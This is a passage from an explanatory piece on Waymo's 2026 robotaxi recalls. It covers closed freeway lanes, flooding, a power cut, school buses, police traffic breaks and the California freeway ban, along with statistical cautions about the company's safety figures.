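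The recall covered the 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, but the figure is not a count of cars that misbehaved. No car had to visit a garage, because Waymo owns them all and could update their software itself. The recall over flooded roads covered 3,791 vehicles and the November recalls covered 4,488, because they applied to different groups of vehicles at different dates.

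The 13 events happened on only three days, so several cars probably met the same closure and the mistakes were not all independent. If so, Waymo might have prevented some of them by detecting the first car's error and blocking the lane on the shared map before the others arrived. The recall report doesn't give the time between the cars, so we can't tell how many.

### Missed closures and wrong priorities

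Waymo attributed the May events to its cars failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car that makes the first mistake leaves its intended conditions without detecting that it has. A car that makes the second may detect the cones and still treat the closed lane as safer. Waymo's wording does not specify how many of the seven cars made each mistake. For Phoenix, the company reported only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

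The two failures need different repairs. A better detector helps a car that fails to detect the cones, but not one that detects them and drives through. A firm rule against entering closed lanes, enforced by something like the safety filters described earlier, would stop the second car, but it works only if the detector finds the closure. Waymo's update addressed both causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may already be in such a zone, which limits the harm if it has entered by mistake. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car in that situation.

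Both readings can apply to the same event. A freeway with roadworks beside the open lanes may be inside a car's ODD, even though the car must not enter the closed lane. A car that steers between the cones into that lane starts in permitted conditions and leaves them through its own mistake.

### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. This suggests that the car recognised the hazard but responded badly to it.

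Even so, Waymo first narrowed its cars' operating domain. The same day, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places in which faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

This kind of restriction doesn't rely on the car to assess the water, and Waymo applied it to the whole fleet within a day. But it reduces service on roads that turn out to be dry, and it doesn't help if a burst pipe floods a street in good weather. It also means that whether a car was outside its intended conditions depends on the date. A trip that Waymo permitted on April 19 could have been outside those conditions on April 21, even though the road and the car's abilities were the same.

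### Cars stopped by a power cut

Waymo cars stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). San Diego's transit authority cited the power cut when it objected to Waymo's expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks.

The California Public Utilities Commission's staff ruled that the objection fell outside their review, partly because the DMV is responsible for road safety. But they had asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during operational disruptions, and Waymo replied with a description of its incident response teams, operational measures and messages to riders.

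Neither account explains why the cars stopped. If the traffic lights were out, the cars may have treated the intersections as outside their permitted conditions and stopped on purpose. Or Waymo may have meant them to cross with care, and they failed to. Either way, a stop that is safe for one car can obstruct traffic when a power cut stops many at once. Requests for remote help could then pile up, as in the earlier example of one operator looking after 20 arms.

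### The freeway ban of November 2026

The closed-lane problem continued after the June update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more events between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. These were probably the three cars that, according to the DMV, entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

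A day after the Burlingame incident, according to Rivers, another Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in such a "traffic break", a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes so that, for example, workers can clear debris from the road ahead. The closure has no cones and moves with the police car, so a map of planned roadworks can't include it, and the robotaxi has to recognize it from what the police are doing.

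Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on November 11. The restriction bars the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). In a statement quoted by Paoletto, the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action. The cars may still use other streets, and Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist on board.

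By November 17 Waymo had also paused freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

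Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, and each appears to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no permanent remedy on November 30, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer. Waymo had already completed the update for this second problem on November 6.

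However, a completed update may not solve the problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

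The table compares the cases by whether the car registered the condition that should have changed its behaviour.

| Case | Did the car register the condition? | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | No, it did not recognise the signs | Freeway restriction, better information about closures |
| Coned-off lanes, Bay Area, May | Unclear | Freeway restriction, then new software |
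| Flooded road | Yes, it slowed down but drove on | Tighter limits on weather and location |
| Power cut | Unclear | Procedures for disruptions |
| School bus | Yes, it stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early | New software, now under federal review |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, until something blocked its view | New software |
| Police traffic break | Unclear | Freeway pause |

In three of the seven cases, the car detected the condition but responded wrongly, so a monitor that only raised an alarm when the car left its ODD might not have helped. But the evidence comes largely from Waymo's own descriptions, and a few publicised cases don't show which problem is more common across the fleet.

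### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events behind the November recall. It describes the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology, and Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim can be true even if the cars handle construction zones badly, because driving through a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash, although it may have put workers in danger.

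An average can also hide a high risk in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have the same crash rate everywhere, and Waymo's rate is 95% lower except in construction zones, which make up one mile in a thousand. If Waymo's rate in those zones were 20 times its usual rate, its cars would be no safer there than human drivers, but its overall crash rate would still be 94.9% lower than theirs.

The closed-lane counts have the opposite weakness, because they don't include how far the cars drove. Waymo reported 13 events in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These counts don't show whether the June update helped, because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring period and had a larger fleet by the autumn. The rate per mile fell by more than two thirds if its cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn period,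 but rose by about 70% if they drove half as many.

The most useful denominator for the rate of wrong entries would be the number of freeway closures the cars encountered. Eleven wrong entries would be alarming in 100 encounters but would suggest a rare fault in 100,000. Waymo's total mileage, which a California State Assembly paper puts at 61.5 million miles since 2023, is less useful because it includes city streets, where a car can't enter a closed freeway lane.

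The counts may also miss events. When a car doesn't recognise a construction zone, its log may record an ordinary trip, and the mistake is found only if a worker, police officer, passenger or later reviewer notices it. If Waymo found only half of the autumn events, there were 22. If Waymo got better at finding events after June, the count could have risen while the cars were improving. Waymo could look for missed events by comparing its cars' routes with official records of lane closures, which don't depend on what the cars detected, but those records would not include an unplanned traffic break.

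Short trials after an update have a similar problem. From October 1 to November 6, Waymo recorded eight events in 37 days, or about one every four and a half days. If events were independent and the November 6 update had changed nothing, there would still have been a 52% chance of three days without an event, so such a gap would have been almost no evidence that the update worked. That chance would have fallen below 5% only after about two weeks, or longer if events come in clusters, as these did. The three entries on November 9 quickly showed that the update had not solved the problem.
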